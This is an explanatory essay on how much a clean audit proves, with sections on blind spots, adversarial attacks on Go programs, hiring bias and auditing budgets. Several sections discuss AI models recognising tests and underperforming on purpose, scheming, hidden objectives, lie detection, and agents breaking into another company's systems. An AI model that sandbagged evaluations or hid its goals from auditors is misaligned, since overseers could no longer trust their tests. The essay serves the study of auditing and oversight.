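With b = 0.2 and a prior of 20%, this floor is 4.8%. If q is 50%, one auditor who finds nothing lowers the probability to 13%, five lower it to 5.3%, and ten lower it almost exactly to the floor. Without a blind spot, ten would lower it to 0.02%.

| Probability before the search | Floor if b = 5% | b = 20% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
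| 50% | 4.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Nobody knows b, but a buyer can use a probability-weighted average of its possible values. A buyer who is 75% sure that auditors have no blind spot, and thinks that any blind spot would cover 80% of flaws, should use 0.25 × 0.8, which is again 0.2.

Adding a second kind of auditor lowers the floor only if it can find some of the flaws that the first kind misses. If each kind misses 20% of flaws, independently of the other, only 4% escape both, and the floor for a 20% prior drops from 4.8% to 1.0%.

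### Superhuman Go programs

The best Go programs seem unlikely to have blind spots, because they learn by playing against themselves. A program that finds a trick for beating itself also learns to defend against it. By 2022 KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one powerful graphics processor, and it played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) expected self-play to have already found most of the easily discovered exploits. Their reasoning resembles the argument for efficient markets, except that KataGo was searching for its own errors.

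Wang and colleagues searched differently, by training a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo.

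The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Most amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but people can learn its trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against one Go program without a computer's help. Strong players had little reason to discover the trick themselves, because it depends on moves that would lose to a competent human.

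The same attack also beat other superhuman programs that the adversary had never played. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. They trained a professional-level program with a different type of network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own habits may never explore the positions that both players misjudge. If so, more self-play would mostly repeat the search that missed those positions.

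### Hiring tests with realistic details

Researchers had been testing language models for hiring bias since at least 2023, often with pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or sex. Two studies from that year found that a simple instruction not to discriminate worked well. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) adapted the same tests and again found very little bias.

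They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some requests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All four models in one comparison became biased, although every request still contained an anti-bias instruction. Across the whole study, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. The models justified their decisions in neutral terms, with no sign of this bias in their written reasoning.

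As with the pooled test of the pymetrics model, a bigger sample would not have found the problem. The test lacked a few paragraphs of text, so this blind spot was far easier to remove than KataGo's. But race and sex are among the first things people check in a hiring model, and Karvonen and Marks worry that biases that get less attention are even harder to detect.

### A conjecture supported by failed searches

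The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values for n true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that exponential time is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, and much of the case for it was a null result. In the lecture notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024), Beame observed that researchers' best efforts over more than 50 years had barely improved on brute force, and he thought it reasonable to conjecture that the best known algorithms reflect how hard such problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed a stronger version of the hypothesis, among other assumptions,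 in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity. He wrote that researchers couldn't be completely confident in these assumptions but were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

AI models refuted both versions in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result, which OpenAI announced first. Both companies checked their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify each step.

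Fortnow explains the OpenAI result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, the algorithm takes at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. It shrinks extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction doesn't fall to one half until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

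The proof was within human understanding. Two researchers posted simpler versions within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later. Experts may have missed the proof partly because few were trying to refute the hypothesis. Fortnow says researchers studied it for what it implied about the difficulty of other problems. As in the earlier model of when auditors give up, someone who considers a refutation very unlikely has little reason to spend years looking for one. Probably only part of the 50 years of effort that Beame described went into searching for a refutation.

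The failed search was still good evidence for a narrower claim. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination of values on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. People who had tried for decades to solve practical formulas much faster were right that this is hard, and the new algorithm doesn't help them. They were wrong to extend the null result to formulas of every size. In the first section's terms, the hypothesis was wrong, but this refutation doesn't let anyone exploit the error.

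A route-planning problem shows how hard it is to infer a limit from slow progress. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) describes a 1976 method for the problem that guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some researchers thought no fast algorithm could improve on that guarantee. In 2020, three researchers improved it by 1/10³⁶. One of them, Nathan Klein, thinks the true limit is 4/3.

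The other case is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes roughly n^ω steps for some exponent ω. Between 1990 and August 2026, researchers and an AI optimiser lowered the best known exponent from about 2.376 to 2.371. In October, an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25, more than 20 times the total improvement from 1990 to August. The earlier slow progress did not mean that 2.37 was near the limit.

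### Flaws that nobody knew how to exploit

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws had been in the software for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Attackers have more reason to search for flaws in PHP than in almost any other program, yet no mass attack had exposed these two.

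Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that auditors had already noticed one of the critical PHP bugs in 2024, during the project's first external security audit in several years. The developers disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other people's software. Nobody knew how an attacker could do serious damage with it, so it seemed less urgent, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

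In August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit funded by OpenAI and discovered how serious the problem was. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Wiz team independently found both flaws a few weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Someone who didn't know where to look might therefore have found nothing, even with a newer model.

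The 2024 audit detected a flaw, but nobody found a way to exploit it, which was part of the reason the developers gave it less priority. But that failure was evidence only about the people who had tried and the tools they had used, and both changed within two years.

### How often long-standing null results fall

People remember these cases because somebody overturned a null result. A program that auditors search for another ten years without finding anything doesn't make the news. To estimate how often long-standing null results are overturned, we would need a list of them made before anyone knew the outcomes.

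OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open mathematics problems and published results on 372 of them on 6 October 2026. In *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow called the work incredibly impressive but pointed out that the model had solved under 10% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the original list.

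A counterexample is the closest equivalent to a new flaw, because it shows that a general claim is false. Leech and colleagues count 78, about 2% of the list. The true share of false claims is probably higher, because some of the other results also disprove general claims, some problems could not have a counterexample, and the average result used only about three hours of ordinary computing. The model's failure on the other 3,600 problems is another null result and doesn't prove that the claims are true. The choice of problems also matters, since OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate.

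These shares depend on how many claims were false to begin with, as well as on how many false claims the experts missed, so none of them is an estimate of b. When 2% of the surviving claims are false, the floor formula gives a b of about 8% if a fifth of the original claims were false, and about 2% if half were.

Fortnow's 2016 post provides another list made before the outcomes were known. It contains three assumptions that researchers relied on without proof: the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the unique games conjecture, and certain limits on what small circuits can compute. In October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and a proof of the unique games conjecture. Experts' failure to find a counterexample to the unique games conjecture had therefore pointed to the right answer. Three assumptions are far too few to estimate how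 often this happens.

Selection explains why people hear about Go and not about a game whose programs nobody has managed to exploit. But it can't easily explain why the same attack beat several Go programs, or why all four models in Karvonen and Marks's comparison became biased. Once a new kind of search had worked on one system, it tended to work on similar ones, as we would expect if they shared a flaw.

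### Models that recognise a test

Unlike PHP's code, which stays the same during an audit, a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluators who find no bias may have learned only how it behaves when tested.

Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability. Models without the ability fail the test 95% of the time, and capable models that try their best fail 10% of the time. If the developer starts with a 20% belief that the model has the ability, a failure should lower that belief to 2.6%. But if there is a 50% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail on purpose, capable models fail 55% of the time and the belief should drop only to 12.6%. Even with a better test that capable models always passed when they tried, the belief would still be 11.6%. The chance of deliberate failure limits how much the developer can learn from a failed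 test, in the same way as b.

This problem arises in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model lacked at least one.

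For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's argument. For each set of results, they asked whether it would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They gave their verdicts in words rather than as likelihood ratios because any numbers would have been highly subjective. They found "moderate confirmation" that the model couldn't reliably do the specific things DeepMind had tested, but only "weak confirmation" of the claims that matter in real use, which are that the model lacked the stealth and awareness needed to scheme.

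One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. The situational awareness tests partly address this, since a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and underperform on it. But the model could have underperformed on those tests too, so they can't rule this out on their own.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. A model with access to similarly important systems might therefore do severe damage even if it failed every test of stealth. This objection seems stronger than the one about deliberate underperformance, because it would apply even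 if the test results were accurate.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. In its original paper, it had listed several ways the argument might fail but maintained that it would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also praised the safety case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to DeepMind. They applied a demanding standard, suited to a deployment decision, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make one or meant it only as research.

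### Adjusting a model until it passes

A developer can also make a null result uninformative, without meaning to deceive anyone, by fitting the model to the audit's prompts. Suppose a model fails 10% of all possible prompts, and an auditor finds 20 failures in a sample of 200. The developer trains the model to answer those 20 prompts correctly, but nothing else about it changes. The model now passes all 200, so the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1.5%, but the true rate is still about 10%. On 200 new prompts, it would have less than a one in a billion chance of passing them all.

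Repeated attempts cause a similar problem even when the auditor uses new prompts each time. An audit with 80% power passes a flawed model 20% of the time. If the developer submits up to five slightly different flawed versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A buyer who initially sees a 20% chance of the flaw and hears only about the pass should lower that estimate to about 14%, instead of the 5% that a single audit would justify. Investors make the same mistake when they trust a trading strategy selected because it would have worked on past prices.

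The attempts to repair KataGo show how differently a program can perform on an old test and a new one. In December 2022, its developer began including examples of the ring attack in its training. Tseng and colleagues report that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. They then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence, and it won 92% of its games with only a slight variation on the old attack. Another adversary won 91% of its games with a new attack, at a lower search setting.

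Tseng and colleagues next tried nine rounds of repair, alternately training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of the time. The repairs helped a little, since the adversary from the last round won only 42% of games when KataGo searched much further ahead.

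Karvonen and Marks had more success with the hiring models that they could modify internally. They identified the patterns of internal activity that represent race and sex and adjusted them to a neutral midpoint. The gaps in interview rates then usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, even with the realistic details. They had found the patterns using artificial examples but tested the repair on real résumés. Their result is therefore much better evidence that a repair worked than the retrained KataGo's perfect record against an adversary it had already been trained to beat.

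## What budget and skill must an evaluator have?

An auditor can compare how hard it is to detect a fund manager's skill, a bettor's edge and a leaked AI benchmark by dividing each effect by the noise in one observation. By that measure, the three searches below are about equally hard. The sample sizes are for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

| What the auditor is looking for | Effect divided by noise | Observations | Time to collect them |
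|---|---|---|---|
| A fund manager who adds 1% a year | 0.06 per month | 1,860 months | 155 years |
| A bettor who wins 55% of bets, compared with break-even | 0.05 per bet | 2,240 bets | 9 NFL seasons |
| A leak of 5% of a benchmark's questions, if the model scores one standard deviation higher on questions it has seen | 0.05 per question | 2,480 questions | Hours |

Shihab and colleagues measured a difference of about one standard deviation after training a small model on four word-for-word copies of each question and answer. The difference fell to 0.70 standard deviations when they trained it on paraphrases, which would double the required sample to about 5,060 questions. It fell to 0.44 when they shuffled the words, which would raise the required sample to about 12,800. A model trained only on the answers showed no measurable difference, so this kind of audit would miss the leak however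 many questions it used.

Auditors can also run out of questions. GSM8K, one of the benchmarks that Opoku and Banahene audited, has only 1,319 test questions. An auditor who used all of them could detect a word-for-word leak only if it covered at least about 7% of them.

These searches differ far more in the time and money they take than in sample size. Nobody can speed up a fund's monthly returns. A bettor has to wait for games, but can expect to profit from the test if the edge is real. A bettor who stakes $11 on each of 2,240 games can expect to make about $1,230 if they win 55% of the time, and to lose about $1,120 if they win half. If each benchmark question costs a cent to run, the contamination audit costs about $25, but the auditor earns nothing from finding a leak unless somebody has offered to pay.

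The quality of the feedback differs too. A bet's result needs no interpretation, whereas a fund's return must be judged against a model of normal returns. The contamination auditor gets answers immediately, but needs some questions known to have leaked and others known not to have leaked to interpret them. Games are also nearly independent of one another, while near-duplicate benchmark questions aren't. AI auditors can get observations by far the most easily, and their harder problem is knowing which ones to collect.

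### From a belief to a budget

An auditor or buyer can plan a search for a flaw in six steps:

1. Name the flaw and the smallest size that matters.
2. Write down how likely the flaw seems now, and how likely it may still seem if the search finds nothing.
3. Convert both probabilities to odds and divide the second by the first. This gives the likelihood ratio that a null result must have.
4. Ask the auditors to search for planted flaws of the same kind, and measure their hit rate.
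5. Calculate how many hours at that hit rate would make a null result strong enough.
6. Check whether the auditors might have a blind spot that puts the target out of reach.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a hidden objective, and wants to lower that to 1% before release. The odds have to fall from 0.25 to 0.0101, so the likelihood ratio must be about 0.04. If the auditors raise no false alarms, they can have at most about a 4% chance of missing the objective if it exists.

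With a constant hit rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding nothing in t hours is about e^(−λt). Setting this equal to the required ratio L gives

t = ln(1/L) / λ

For L = 0.04, ln(1/L) is about 3.2. Auditors who find such a flaw once per 200 hours of searching therefore need about 640 hours, which costs $64,000 at $100 an hour. At one find per 2,000 hours, they need about 6,400 hours and $640,000, and at a hit rate of zero, no budget is enough.

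The next table gives the hours for other starting beliefs and targets, at one find per 200 hours.

| Probability before the search | Hours to reach 5% | Hours to reach 1% | Hours to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 330 | 790 |
| 20% | 310 | 640 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 590 | 920 | 1,380 |

The required budget depends much more on the auditors' skill than on the prior. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that the model has the flaw, instead of 20%, needs 43% more hours to reach 1%, whereas auditors who take ten times as long to find a flaw on average need ten times as many hours. A team with one 40-hour week can lower the probability from 20% to 1% only if it would find such a flaw in about 12 hours on average.

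A bounty is an expensive way to buy the same search. Under the earlier stopping rule, the company would have to offer $2 million to keep someone who works only for money searching until the probability fell to 1%. It would pay only if that person found the objective, but the expected payment is still about $384,000, six times the fixed fee. However, the fixed fee pays auditors for their hours however little effort they make, so the company also has to make sure that they really search.

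### Measuring the hit rate

In the auditing game described earlier, the three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data needed about 14 researcher-hours per find. At that rate, 45 hours of searching without a find would lower the probability that the model is biased from 20% to 1%. But with only three finds, the 95% interval is about 6 to 69 hours per find, so the required budget could be anywhere from 19 to 220 hours. The team without that access found nothing in 70 hours, so the data give no upper limit on the budget such a team would need.

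An AI agent's auditing budget is most naturally counted in runs rather than hours. In AuditBench, the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built, using only ordinary chat, would need 2 runs to reduce its chance of missing the excessive concern for animal welfare to at most 4%, 11 for the habit of agreeing with mistaken users, and about 50 for the scepticism about AI laws. A buyer who doesn't know which flaw to expect should budget for enough runs to find the hard ones.

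*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, also counts its budget in runs. To be 99% confident that an outcome occurs in fewer than 5% of runs, an auditor needs 90 runs in which it never occurs. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 459 runs. If the agent normally makes several attempts and keeps the best, all of them count as one run.

Before measuring how often an audit finds a planted flaw, researchers have to check that the model has the flaw. In one experiment, Opoku and Banahene tried to leak 100 science questions into a small model's training, but the model's accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points. Their training examples ended with the letter of the right option, whereas their scoring method compared the text of the options. The model had mostly learned to favour whichever option came first. The usual measure of training progress looked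 normal, and only an accuracy check they had fixed in advance revealed the failure. Without it, they might have blamed the audit for missing a leak that had not worked.

### How a blind spot defeats the plan

The 640-hour figure assumes that the auditors could eventually find any version of the flaw. If they can never find a share b of the possible flaws, the likelihood ratio can't fall below b, as the previous section showed. The company needs a ratio of about 0.04, so a blind spot of 5% makes its target unreachable. The table assumes that the auditors find every other flaw at the usual rate of one per 200 hours.

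| Share of flaws the auditors can't find | Hours to go from 20% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 640 |
| 2% | 770 |
| 3% | 910 |
| 4% | 1,560 |
| 5% | Never (1.2% at best) |
| 20% | Never (4.8% at best) |

Proving that an auditor's blind spot is small enough would be very difficult. By the rule of three, auditors would have to find all of about 75 kinds of planted flaw to show with 95% confidence that their blind spot covers less than 4% of kinds. AuditBench has 14 kinds. An auditor who found all 14 could still have a blind spot of 19%, in which case finding nothing in a model couldn't lower a 20% belief that it is biased below 4.6%. The planted flaws would also have to be a random sample of the flaws a model might have, which isn't possible when some of those flaws haven't been imagined yet.

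A company that suspects a blind spot should spend its next $64,000 on a different kind of auditor rather than on another 640 hours from the same team.

### Access, data and computing

Developers also limit what auditors can see and do. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. This was the only external investigation, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Three people working six eight-hour days put in 144 hours in total. A search of that length could lower a 20% belief in a hidden flaw to 1% only if people working under the same restrictions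 would find the flaw in about 45 hours on average.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each of three resources helps an auditor. Their "auditors" were small neural networks, called probes, which they trained to do three tasks:

- estimate the fairness gap of a classifier, meaning the difference between its average predictions for two groups
- detect when a developer has answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input
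- detect when a language model is lying.

For each task, they varied the probe's access to the model, its data (the number of queries or transcripts) and its computing (the size of the probe). Access ranged from the model's final answer to its confidence and then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation). They ran each combination 64 times.

They measured performance on the two detection tasks by the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

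| Task | More access | More data | More computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 1 to 3 points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points, with a large enough probe | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
| Manipulated answers | AUC rises by 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little help beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | AUC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, then by at most 0.01 per layer | AUC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUC rises by at most 0.035 with a probe 25 times as large |

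The fairness result nearly follows from the definition of a fairness gap, which is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who sees enough outputs therefore gains little from seeing the internals. The researchers also trained each probe on 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps they already knew, and few real auditors have such a training set.

Detecting manipulated answers required access to more than the classifier's decisions. Probes that saw only its yes-or-no decision had an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance level, however much data or computing they had. A false yes looks the same as a true one, but the calculation behind it is harder to fake. The value of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues had their simulated developer replace the model's answer with its response to a different input, one that received the opposite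 decision with similar confidence. In an earlier version, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite decision. The model's confidence on those inputs was usually low, so confidence alone was enough to detect the manipulation almost every time.

The lie-detection task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Users asked the models whether statements were true, and hidden instructions told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to one hidden layer more than made up for having far fewer transcripts. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

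These probes were much worse at detecting lies of a kind they hadn't trained on. With the most data and access, their AUC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who has stated a harmful purpose. On one new kind, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the first kind of lie. This is a serious problem for the budget procedure, because a hit rate measured on one kind of lie may greatly overstate the hit rate on another.

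The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so the numbers are unlikely to apply to commercial models. Other methods might do better than these probes with the same resources. The general pattern is more believable because there is a clear reason for each task's requirements.

### Replacing one resource with another

Goyal and colleagues argue that audit rules should specify access, data and computing together rather than access alone. A developer that won't reveal a model's internals could offer more queries instead. That would be reasonable for a fairness audit but useless for detecting manipulated answers, where no number of yes-or-no decisions made up for the missing access. For detecting lies, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer were slightly less useful than 100 with one. The exception was Mistral, one of the four models, for which extra data could make up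 for missing layers.

In other audits, evaluators can use computation in place of data or access. Computation replaced queries in the audit of GPT-4.1-mini described earlier, and the most successful tool in AuditBench relied on a second AI model rather than on the audited model's internals.

A better question can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers companies that resell access to AI models and may secretly send some queries to a cheaper model than the one advertised. If a company diverts 1% of queries, and the cheaper model always gives a certain answer that the advertised model never gives, an auditor who asks that question 300 times has a 95% chance of catching the company. If the cheaper model gives the answer 60% of the time and the advertised model 50%, the auditor needs about 1.55 million queries for 80% power.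 Halving the share of diverted queries doubles the number needed in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

An auditor with a small budget may do better to spend a week looking for a question with a distinctive answer than sending more queries. Auditors can also save queries by pairing job applications that differ only in the name.

### What to report after finding nothing

A reader can judge a null result only if the auditors describe the search. Their report should state:

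- the flaw they looked for, the smallest size that mattered, and whether they chose it before seeing the results
- how many independent tests they ran or hours they searched, and with what settings
- their power or hit rate and their false-alarm rate, and how they measured them, or that they didn't
- the largest flaw that the results still allow
- the kinds of flaw that their method can't find
- what access, data and computing they had, and what the developer refused
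- how many earlier versions or audits failed, and whether the developer had seen the tests
- who chose and paid them, and who could edit or withhold their findings
- which version of the model they tested, and which changes would make the result out of date.

Test settings can affect scores more than they seem to. Opoku and Banahene at first limited each maths answer to 320 tokens, which cut off 29.8% of the answers from one of the five models. When they raised the limit, that model's score rose from 71% to 93%. Their null result held, but readers would have needed to know about the limit to ask whether the result depended on it.

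They also reported the largest flaw consistent with their results. For four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the upper end of the 95% interval for the model's advantage on the original wording was about five points or less. For two others it was about 20 points. Reporting only "no contamination found" for all ten would have left out this difference.

Auditors should also publish the result of each individual test so that others can repeat the analysis. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) includes this check in its rules for auditing claims that a compressed model, made smaller to be cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. It labels a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the test was too small to show that the two models' accuracy differs by less than the margin stated in the claim, or by less than 2 percentage points if the claim states none. A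 claim with this label may still be true, because the label describes only the evidence for it.

Most published evaluations have left out much of this information. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting template in *Audit Cards* that covers several of the items above, including who paid the auditors and when the findings expire. They scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated but only 0.35 for describing the auditors' access and resources. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the auditors were chosen and paid. The scores measure only how thoroughly the reports described the work, so some of these evaluations may have been excellent. But without knowing the auditors'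 resources, a reader can't estimate how likely the search was to find anything.

### When the prior and the hit rate are guesses

Anyone who relies on a clean audit is already assuming that the auditors would probably have found the flaw. Writing down a hit rate makes that assumption explicit, so other people can test it on planted flaws. This is a reason to give a figure like 640 hours, even though a sceptic could object that it is a guess because nobody knows the prior or the hit rate. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case avoided numerical likelihood ratios out of a similar concern.

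The auditors don't need to agree on a prior, because they can report the likelihood ratio and each reader can apply it to their own starting belief. The hit rate is a harder problem, and they should report a range for it.

Suppose auditors search for a flaw for 640 hours and find nothing. Readers' priors that the flaw exists range from 10% to 40%, and the hit rate if it exists could be anywhere from one find per 100 hours to one per 1,000. The probability that the flaw exists is then between 0.02% and 26%. That range is too wide to support a decision, but much of it comes from uncertainty about the hit rate. If tests on planted flaws narrowed the hit rate to between one find per 150 hours and one per 300, the range would shrink to between 0.2% and 7.3%, even if readers still disagreed about the prior.

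Buyers also need to plan for the pessimistic end of the range. Suppose a buyer thinks that hit rates of one find per 200 hours and one per 2,000 hours are equally likely. Lowering the probability of a flaw from 20% to 1% would then take about 5,000 hours without a find. Averaging the two rates gives a budget of only about 1,170 hours, but a null result after that long would lower the probability only to about 6.5%, because evaluators could easily have missed the flaw if the lower rate was the true one.

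Opoku and Banahene couldn't check how well the gap they had measured on private questions applied to the public ones, so they reported results for five possible mismatches, chosen in advance, from 0 to 10 percentage points. In a simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points, their interval contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time when they assumed no mismatch. When they allowed for 5 points, the interval contained it more than 99.9% of the time but was about twice as wide.
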